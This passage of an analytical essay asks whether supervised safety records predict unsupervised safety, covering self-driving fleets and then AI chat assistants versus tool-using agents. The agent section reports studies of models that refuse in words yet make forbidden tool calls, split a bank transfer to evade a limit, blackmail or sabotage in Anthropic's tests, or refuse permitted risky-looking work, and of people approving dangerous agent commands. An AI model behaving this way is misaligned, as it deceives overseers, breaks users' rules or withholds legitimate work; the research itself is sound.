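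Tesla uses the figure to support its request that FSD be allowed to start maneuvers even when the monitor has just warned the driver. FSD did this about 13 million times in North America in those two months.

Tesla also compared where its trained test drivers in Europe looked before changing lanes. Before moving right, 91.8% of those using FSD checked a mirror, side window or screen at least once, compared with 81.4% of those driving by hand. The figures for moves to the left were almost equal. This is decent evidence that trained employees don't stop checking when FSD is on. But the measure is lenient, because one glance in five seconds is enough and a look at the central screen counts.

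The fatigue result looks more impressive, but it does not adjust for time of day, trip length or type of driver. On North American highways, Tesla's monitor detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD, about a third of the 1.34 detected without it. Supervising may well be less tiring than steering for hours.

A difference in night driving could produce the same figures. Suppose drivers have 0.3 fatigue events per 1,000 miles by day and 4 by night, whether or not they use FSD. If 4% of FSD miles and 28% of manual miles were at night, the rates would be 0.45 with FSD and 1.34 without it, almost exactly what Tesla found. A difference that extreme is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but owners who work night shifts may be less likely to have bought FSD. A drowsy driver who is tired of warnings may also switch FSD off and drive home manually, so that the next fatigue event counts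 toward the manual total.

Tesla could estimate the catch rate much more accurately with the kind of data it already collects. Its engineers could search for moments when FSD made a serious mistake, including those with no takeover, and then check the cabin camera footage and whether the driver responded. This would show how often a driver's state led to a missed failure, while fatigue events and warnings describe only the state itself.

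### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

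The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, from a vehicle to a bicycle to something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to wait one second at that point, partly to avoid braking hard for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over.

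The operator was looking down. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked towards it for nearly a third of the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

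She had completed three weeks of training and had driven that route 73 times with the system on. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance. Its test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. On her previous pass along the same road that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and nothing had happened.

Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one and disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the video.

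The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that anyone would lose vigilance after dozens of uneventful loops, so the investigators blamed the operator for a predictable effect of the job. But the operator was watching a television show, which is more than a lapse in vigilance and was against Uber's rules. Still, Uber's plan for emergencies depended on the operator, and the company seldom checked whether operators were watching the road, though it had the means to. Whoever deserves the blame, the crash shows that an employer can assume for a long time that its operators will catch most of the system's errors without finding out that they won't.

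### Test drivers and customers

Companies often present trained operators as safer supervisors than ordinary owners, and on average they probably are. A company can select them, teach them where the software is weak, ban phones and dismiss those who break the rules.

Test operators' work also resembles the long, monotonous watches that Mackworth studied. Uber's operators could drive for up to ten hours a day and for as long as four and a half hours before a mandatory break, often on the same loop. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet while watching the road. Owners usually make shorter trips that they have chosen to take.

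However, owners have had little or no training, carry passengers and phones, and may have bought the system so they could be less attentive. The title of IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* gives the main finding of a survey of regular users of three such systems.

Catch rates therefore don't transfer well between trained operators and customers. If trained operators catch more of the software's failures, a test program will have fewer crashes than customers would with the same software, and its crash record will understate those failures by more than the customers' record would.

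### Better software, less attentive drivers

Zhao and colleagues, like Koopman and Osyk, expect people to supervise less well as the software improves. The NTSB cites supporting research from 1982, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

In the example below, each version of the software fails less often than the last, and supervisors become less attentive in response. As before, 0.1 crashes per million miles are unavoidable, and supervisors cause no crashes.

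| Version | Failures per million miles | Catch rate | Failures missed | Supervised crash rate | Unsupervised crash rate | Unsupervised ÷ supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10.1 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.1 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

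Version 4 fails a fifth as often as version 2, but its supervised crash rate is 50% higher. A regulator who watched only that rate might order the company to go back to version 2. Versions 1 and 5 have the same supervised crash rate, although version 1 is about 34 times as dangerous without a supervisor. The supervised rate stays the same whenever the failure rate falls by some factor and the share of failures that supervisors miss rises by the same factor.

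The last column falls throughout, so supervised mileage becomes a better guide to driverless safety as the software matures. However, the crash record can't show how mature a fleet's software is.

Individual drivers can't judge this from experience either. An owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a failure that leads to a crash about once every eight years with version 1, and once in nearly 400 years with version 5. Drivers probably stay alert because of smaller errors, such as hesitation at a junction or a poor choice of lane. If engineers fix those first, the ride becomes smoother and drivers pay less attention, while the dangerous failures remain. If version 3's dangerous failures stayed the same but the catch rate fell from 0.93 to 0.85, the supervised crash rate would rise from 0.24 to 0.40.

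It is uncertain how strong this feedback is on real roads. In the 1993 experiment, volunteers supervised automation of constant reliability about equally badly whether it was fairly reliable or rather unreliable, so consistent performance may reduce people's attention as much as good performance does. Tesla's crash rate with FSD fell on busier town streets, which suggests that any loss of attention there did not cancel out the improvement in the software. The rate rose slightly on highways, where FSD has the least to do and drivers have the most reason to relax, but that rise could be chance.

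## What happened when the driver was removed

Once a company removes the supervisor from the car, failures the supervisor would have caught become crashes that researchers can count. Waymo, Tesla and Cruise, a company that General Motors owned, have all moved from supervised to driverless cars on city streets.

### San Francisco with and without safety drivers

Waymo and Cruise began running cars without a safety driver in San Francisco at about the same time. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared the two companies' driverless cars with Uber drivers and with test cars that had a safety driver on board. All the driving was on the city's surface streets, mostly where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less.

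| Type of driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 (14.9–16.2) |
| Test cars with a safety driver, four companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 (13.3–18.5) |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 (7.7–23.6) |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 (38.6–85.2) |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 (37.2–102) |

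The supervised test cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Using their crash rate to predict the driverless rate would have been about right for Waymo but off by a factor of nearly four for Cruise, even though both companies had gone through the same supervised stage of California's permit system.

Cruise's crash rate is too high to be bad luck. Waymo's result is less certain, because 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the supervised rate. Chen and Shladover consider the driverless samples too small to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

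If Cruise's cars had crashed at the pooled rate while they had safety drivers, those drivers must have prevented about 45 more crashes per million miles than they caused, or one every 22,000 miles. But the pooled rate also covers Waymo, Lyft and Zoox, whose systems were at different stages of development, and Cruise's cars may always have crashed more often than the others. That can't explain the whole gap if Cruise drove more than 2.4 million of the 9.2 million supervised miles. Even if all 145 supervised crashes were Cruise's, its cars would then have crashed fewer than 60 times per million miles, which was their rate without a safety driver.

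Chen and Shladover's supervised count includes 26 crashes in which automated driving ended just before the impact, but none that a safety driver prevented.

Differences in reporting make the driverless cars look worse. Companies must report every driverless crash to NHTSA, however slight the damage, while Uber drivers may not tell Uber about every scrape. Driving hours probably make the driverless cars look better, since they drove more at night, when fewer people are out. Neither difference explains why Cruise crashed four times as often as Waymo, because both companies had to follow the same federal reporting rule and drove mostly at night. Their cars may have driven in different neighborhoods, which the study does not compare.

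The choice of human benchmark matters even more. Cruise had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. That claim relied on a University of Michigan paper's estimate that human drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles, about four times the rate in Uber's reports. Chen and Shladover suspect that the paper counted some crashes twice and chose too high a rate for the city as a whole. They found that Cruise had roughly 60 crashes per million miles, which is slightly below the Michigan paper's human rate but almost four times the rate in Uber's reports.

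### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo now has enough driverless mileage to base comparisons on injuries, which are much harder to overlook than scrapes. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
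| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This adjustment is necessary because human crash rates vary widely from place to place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates differ much less, at 0.67 and 0.56.

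Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction, so they probably understate how often human drivers crash. As with Tesla's US average, the human fleet includes older cars, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from the vehicle rather than the driving software.

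Most of the remaining injury crashes are of a kind that a careful driver can't always avoid. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, compared with a predicted 169. Many of these belong to *b*, the crashes that happen with or without a supervisor, because no supervisor could have prevented them.

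IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). To make the two comparable, the researchers kept only crashes that a typical human driver would report to the police. They also discarded about a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or did not describe real crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Axios adds that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily, so IIHS could not calculate rates for the others.

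Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in one of four cities, Austin. Waymo's figures for Austin now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The two results cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right. Still, a good average across several cities did not guarantee a good result in each.

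Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths. Waymo's headline results combine deaths with serious injuries. There were about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, but Waymo's count could rise because it leaves a case out until it has obtained the police report. The mileage is also weak evidence about safety on other kinds of road. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

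Waymo got to this point with comparatively little supervised driving. Kothari recalls that in 2020 Waymo reported that its first 10 million autonomous miles had taken ten years and the next 10 million had taken one. Nearly all of those 20 million miles were driven with a safety driver. By May 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 500 times as far with FSD, but Tesla had barely begun to drive without supervision. Total supervised mileage would therefore have been a very poor guide to which company could remove its drivers first.

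### Tesla's Robotaxi with a monitor on board

Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars. A safety monitor rode in the front of each car with a finger on a kill switch. Electrek reported that by late October the cars had driven 250,000 miles and had four crashes. It also pointed out that there were no data on how many crashes the monitors had prevented.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's Robotaxis had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, and Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* says that two of them, in July and October 2025, caused minor injuries. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that Tesla waited five months before adding to its July report that someone had been hurt and taken to hospital. Tesla was also still redacting every description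 of how the crashes happened.

Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, and EVXL compared it with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. By these comparisons, the Robotaxi crashes four to nine times as often as a human driver. The comparisons are unfair to Tesla, as the San Francisco figures are to driverless cars, because a company must report contacts that most drivers would never report to the police. The Robotaxi's rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles is close to what Uber drivers reported in San Francisco. That rate may be too high, because Fortune's mileage estimate is based on a count of paid miles, and taxis also drive between passengers.

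### Tesla's Robotaxi without a monitor

Tesla began gradually removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, and driverless mileage grew slowly at first. On July 22 Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later the total had passed 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and by the end of September it was nearly 2 million.

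The federal reports show more incidents than that phrase suggests. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of the company, counts 24 crashes of driverless Robotaxis through September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Most were presumably minor, so Elluswamy's description may be defensible, depending on what Tesla considers notable.

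| Phase | Miles | Crashes reported to NHTSA | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 17.5 |
| Without a monitor, January 22 to September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 | about 12 |

Tesla's crash rate did not jump the way Cruise's did when the monitors were removed. There were so few crashes, though, that the driverless rate could be anywhere from about a third of the monitored rate to nearly one and a half times it. Tesla also updated the software and moved into new cities between the two phases, so removing the monitors was not the only change. The monitors' main control was a stop button, so they may have prevented fewer crashes than a safety driver with a steering wheel and pedals would have. If so, removing them would make less difference.

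Driverless Robotaxi crashes seem to have grown more slowly than mileage, although Motorhead argues that Robotaxi crashes have grown faster. The driverless cars had nine crashes in roughly their first 400,000 miles, through July, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so their crash rate fell from about 20 per million miles to about 10.

Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service on October 22. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometers, or 3.1 million miles, in seven cities by October 18. Nobody had been hurt, no airbag had deployed, and no car had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla calculated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

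The brief lists California among the states where the cars had driven, though Motorhead points out that Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides there. Some of the miles might therefore have had a person at the wheel, but probably not many. Mileage grew from nearly 2 million to 3.1 million in 18 days, or about 430,000 miles a week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports 558,000 miles without a monitor in Tesla's best week, which ended on October 18, so driverless miles alone could account for the growth.

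The claim that nobody was hurt is harder to reconcile with the federal reports. Motorhead's count includes a driverless crash in August or September after which someone went to hospital. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, may describe the same crash. In Dallas in September, a Robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. The entry doesn't state whether a monitor was on board. Tesla could reasonably leave such an event out of a comparison with police records, since few people call the police about a pothole, but "no injuries" would then mean only that there were no injuries of the kind police record.

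### What 3.1 million miles can rule out

A record without a single airbag deployment sounds impressive, but its value depends on how many deployments one would have expected. In Tesla's submission to RDW, customers supervising FSD away from highways had about 0.34 major collisions per million miles. At that rate, 3.1 million miles would produce about one:

3.1 × 0.34 ≈ 1.05

If removing the supervisor had no effect on safety, Tesla would have had about a 35% chance, e^(−1.05), of recording no major collisions. By the rule of three, the true driverless rate could be as high as 3/3.1, or 0.97 major collisions per million miles. That is nearly three times the supervised rate, so we can't rule out that supervisors had been preventing almost two-thirds of the major collisions.

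This record also can't show that the cars drive more safely than Tesla's customers do by hand. On the same mix of non-highway roads, manually driven Teslas had about 0.70 major collisions per million miles. At that rate, they would have had about two on average over this distance, with an 11% chance of having none. These estimates also depend on which streets the Robotaxis used. At FSD's supervised rates, the expected number ranges from 0.4 if they drove only on arterials to 1.9 if they drove only on local roads.

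The record is more informative when compared with Tesla's human benchmark. If the cars had the same crash rate as the average driver, four airbag deployments would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 2%. With 95% confidence, the driverless rate is at least 25% below that benchmark. The result for injuries is stronger, because nine injury crashes would be expected and none were observed, so the true rate would be at most a third of the human one. If the pothole incident in Dallas counts as an injury crash, that limit rises to about half.

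The benchmark amounts to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, a little less than the 3.25 that Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, so it doesn't look inflated. But the comparison is fair only if the benchmark describes the streets and hours in which the Robotaxis operate, and a citywide, day-and-night average would not.

The supervised mileage doesn't enter this calculation either. Three million driverless miles are enough to conclude that the cars are probably safer than an average driver in an average car, but too few to tell whether they are as safe as FSD with a supervisor, or as Waymo. Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is 0.29 per million miles. A fleet with that rate would have about a 40% chance of driving 3.1 million miles without such a crash.

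Tesla would need about 8.8 million driverless miles without a major collision to show, with the same confidence, that its cars do no worse alone than with a supervisor on such roads. The 10 million "autonomous" miles it announced on December 2 would be enough if all of them were driverless and none ended in a major collision. Tesla has not confirmed that they were all driverless. To get from 3.1 million to 10 million in six and a half weeks, the driverless fleet would have had to average more than a million miles a week, about twice its best week up to then. This is possible because the fleet has been growing quickly. Its weekly mileage in Austin rose 30% in one week in October.

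### Help from outside the car

Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco still had remote staff monitoring them, as Chen and Shladover mention. The SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the system while it keeps driving, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

If a delivery truck blocks a narrow street and the car stops behind it, an employee providing remote assistance might confirm that the car may cross the center line. The software would then choose the path and watch for oncoming traffic. With remote driving, the employee would drive the car around the truck.

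Motorhead found five Robotaxi crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two it did not record a remote operator in the field meant for that purpose. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. The contrast suggests that Tesla relies more on remote driving, although Waymo and Zoox staff might have driven cars remotely without crashing.

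These five crashes belong to *t*, the crashes that human supervision causes. Counting them against the software would be a mistake, but so would leaving out the failures that made the operator necessary. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post from BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories, argues that a car that stops and hands over to an operator is working as designed. That is fair as far as safety goes if the car stops somewhere safe, but a car that stops in a live traffic lane creates a danger before anyone can help.

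Remote staff hide only some kinds of failure. They can't react in time if the software suddenly turns across the path of a van, so driverless mileage exposes nearly all failures of that kind. But they can rescue a car that is confused but stationary, and a mileage total doesn't show how often they do. A company could show how much its record depends on remote staff by publishing the number of remote interventions per thousand miles, with advice and driving counted separately. This dependence matters more as a fleet grows. Tesla's fleet has about 1,300 cars, and if it ever had a million, staff might not be able to respond as quickly to each one.

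### Choosing the streets

A company also decides where and when its cars drive without a supervisor. When Tesla expanded to Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando, it limited service to quieter neighborhoods away from the city centers, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Live in the Future. The cars run from six in the morning until midnight, so they are not driving after the bars close. Waymo's service areas, by contrast, include downtown San Francisco and central Los Angeles.

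Restricting the operating domain is a sensible way to introduce driverless cars, but easy streets may then explain part of a low crash rate. Most of Tesla's evidence also comes from Austin, which accounted for 438,000 of the 558,000 driverless miles in the week to October 18. A problem that appears only in Miami could therefore go unnoticed in the total for some time.

The Robotaxis also run slightly different software from customers' cars. Motorhead describes it as a modified version of FSD. A clean record in Austin is therefore evidence about that version on those streets, with Tesla's remote staff available. An owner who wanted to send a car across the country alone would need evidence from that car's software version and from the roads on its route.

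## Whether safe chat use predicts safe AI agents

A chat assistant's good safety record may depend heavily on people catching its mistakes, because they read its answers before acting on them. The record could also be a poor predictor of agent safety if a model behaves differently once it has tools.

### What the user of a chat assistant does

Suppose a father asks a chat assistant how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the answer is ten times too high. He doubts it because the volume would fill a cup, so he checks the leaflet in the box and gives the correct dose instead.

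The company that runs the assistant sees only the question and the answer. The conversation would look the same if the answer had been right, or if he had trusted the wrong answer and poisoned the child. Some users complain or press a thumbs-down button, but someone who has just found the right dose has little reason to go back and report the wrong one.

Mistakes that users fail to catch are also hard to count. A person who follows bad tax advice may pay a penalty a year later and never tell the AI company. In driving, the car logs a takeover, and a serious crash usually leads to a police report. For chat, it is largely unknown how often users catch mistakes and how often harm occurs despite their supervision, so the belief that people have used it mostly without disaster rests more on impression than on measurement.

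A developer could recover part of the missing information by running a sample of chat answers that contain commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer. The share that did damage would show how often users received dangerous commands. That share would still be an imperfect predictor of how often agents do damage, because an agent might check a folder's contents before deleting it and avoid the mistake.

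Users filter out harmful answers only if they want to avoid harm. Someone who asks for help stealing patient records will use a helpful answer, so the main protection is the model's refusal. Most controlled comparisons of models with and without tools test such refusals, so they provide little evidence about unintended errors such as a wrong dose.

### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched plain-chat and tool-use versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each version once to five openly available models. The tools included one that changes a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required authorization.

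| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

*The last column is calculated from the other rates that Gupta and colleagues report.*

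Qwen and Llama each refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat. With tools, Qwen made an unsafe call on half of the requests it had refused in chat, more than twice Llama's share. Their chat refusal rates would not have predicted that difference. Within each model, though, requests refused in chat were less likely to lead to an unsafe call, so chat behavior partly predicts tool use.

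Command R has the lowest rates mainly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The comparison is flawed because the wording changed along with the tools, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Only the versions with tools named a tool to use, so the phrasing may explain part of the gap. A general instruction to put safety first cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls on refused requests from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. The five models are also much weaker than those that companies now use as agents.

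In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) changed only whether the model had tools, keeping the prompts and rules the same. They ran 1,500 trials in a simulated bank that limited transfers to $1,000 each and banned splitting larger payments to get around the limit. The requests were ordinary, but some were complicated by vague descriptions, arithmetic, claims of authority or an emergency.

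With a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 broke the rules on 63% of plain requests and 85% of vague ones. Mistral 7B never broke them on plain requests but did on 76% of vague ones. In one example, a model in chat refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but when given the tool, it made two $1,000 transfers.

These figures make the effect of tools look more clear-cut than it is. A model that can't move money can't break a transfer limit, so the chat trials could only reveal bad advice. Yu and colleagues write that both models complied perfectly in chat, but in their results Mistral's advice broke the rules in up to 18% of trials. In emergencies, its violation rate was 18% both with and without the tool.

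Yu and colleagues' comparison of attempted and completed violations is also hard to interpret. Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the arithmetic trials where software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of those where the software allowed them. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the blocking, but the lower figure comes from the trials without blocking.

They remark that everyday use may rarely combine the pressures that cause failures, which matters when judging a long chat record. Users can then grow confident after many uneventful conversations, much as drivers do after many uneventful miles.

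### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also write a refusal and make the forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in 17,420 simulated tasks with six leading models of early 2026. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it also made a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the shares to between 1% and 31% across the six models.

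Anyone who read only the final replies, as a chat user does, would have counted all of those runs as refusals. Some of the runs were less serious than they sound, however. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message after the last tool call, so the count includes a model that opened a patient database and then declined to pass on the records. Opening the database was already a violation, but sending out the records would have been worse.

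*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were better at avoiding forbidden actions. The researchers built 2,787 families of tasks, each with four versions of the same work: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine, and an openly harmful one. They tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 1,000 of the families.

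| Model | Forbidden tasks that look routine: forbidden action avoided | Permitted tasks that look risky: task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 45.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 71.6% | 53.8% |

GPT-5.5's safety score is impressive, but an agent that refuses most risky-looking work has fewer chances to do harm. Developers will want to make it more useful, and its safety record might not hold for a less cautious version. Usefulness and safety don't have to conflict, though. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to revise the agent's reasoning before each action, which raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 57.8% while its score on forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%.

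AgentBoundary has no chat version, so it can't test whether chat behavior predicts agent behavior. It does show that whether an action is allowed may depend on what the agent discovers partway through a task, which chat tests can't cover. For example, a manager's request to send the quarterly figures to the team's mailing list gives an agent no reason to refuse, but the agent may then find a competitor's address on the list.

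A language model simulated the test environments, and automated judges scored the results. Human raters came within one point of the judges' safety scores 96.7% of the time, but a one-point difference on the four-point scale can separate a pass from a fail.

### Evidence that safety carries over

Other experiments show that safety learned in chat can carry over to tool use, though not reliably. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages. The models fetched a page 95% to 100% of the time when asked to summarize it. When asked to use the same page for something harmful, six models fetched it 44% to 90% of the time and the seventh, Mistral-7B, fetched it 8% of the time. Three commercial models fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with at least 93% of harmless ones.

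Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without any tools. In three models that kept using the tool for harmless requests, harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points. The training worked less reliably in the others. Fetching a page is a mild action, and a model that doesn't fetch one can still be unsafe. Mistral-7B, for example, rarely used the tool but answered 60% of the harmful requests without it.

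Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a larger effect in a stronger model. Its tests put a model in a fictional company, where it can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The model had no tools in these conversations and faced no dilemma itself, yet its rate of misconduct in the tests fell from 22% to about 1%.

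The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Examples of good behavior in near-copies of the test scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%, but it fell further when the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well. These results suggest that a model can learn principles in conversation and apply them when it acts.

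*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic adds that its methods of checking models can't yet rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

Opus 4's chat record also failed to predict its behavior as an agent. Nearly all safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say that such training had been enough for models used mostly for chat but wasn't enough for agents. Anthropic found the problem, and confirmed that its repair worked, by testing models as agents. Even when chat training makes an agent safer, chat behavior can still be a poor measure of the agent's safety.

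In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had less success with a different kind of training. Researchers added a stage of training on documents about well-behaved AI, and the model's scores rose on chat tests but not on agent tests. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the chat scores by a similar amount, so their moral content may not have caused the improvement.

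Measurements inside models also suggest that at least some of the machinery behind refusals in chat works in agents, but less strongly. Gupta and colleagues identified an internal signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and a weak signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) likewise found that the extra instructions and tool descriptions in an agent's input weaken signals related to refusal.

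### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Many people supervise agents by approving their actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Neither figure is an error rate, since users can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, or approve a dangerous command without reading it.

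Anthropic measured the catch rate more directly by paying 1,053 testers to work with the agent on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the company replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Psychologists have found a similar decline in people who watch for rare events.

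An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic now uses the check by default in place of most approvals.

The study supports a product decision that Anthropic wanted to make, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People might be more careful with their own company's database. They might also be less careful than the testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the results, accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's separate claim that the check protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

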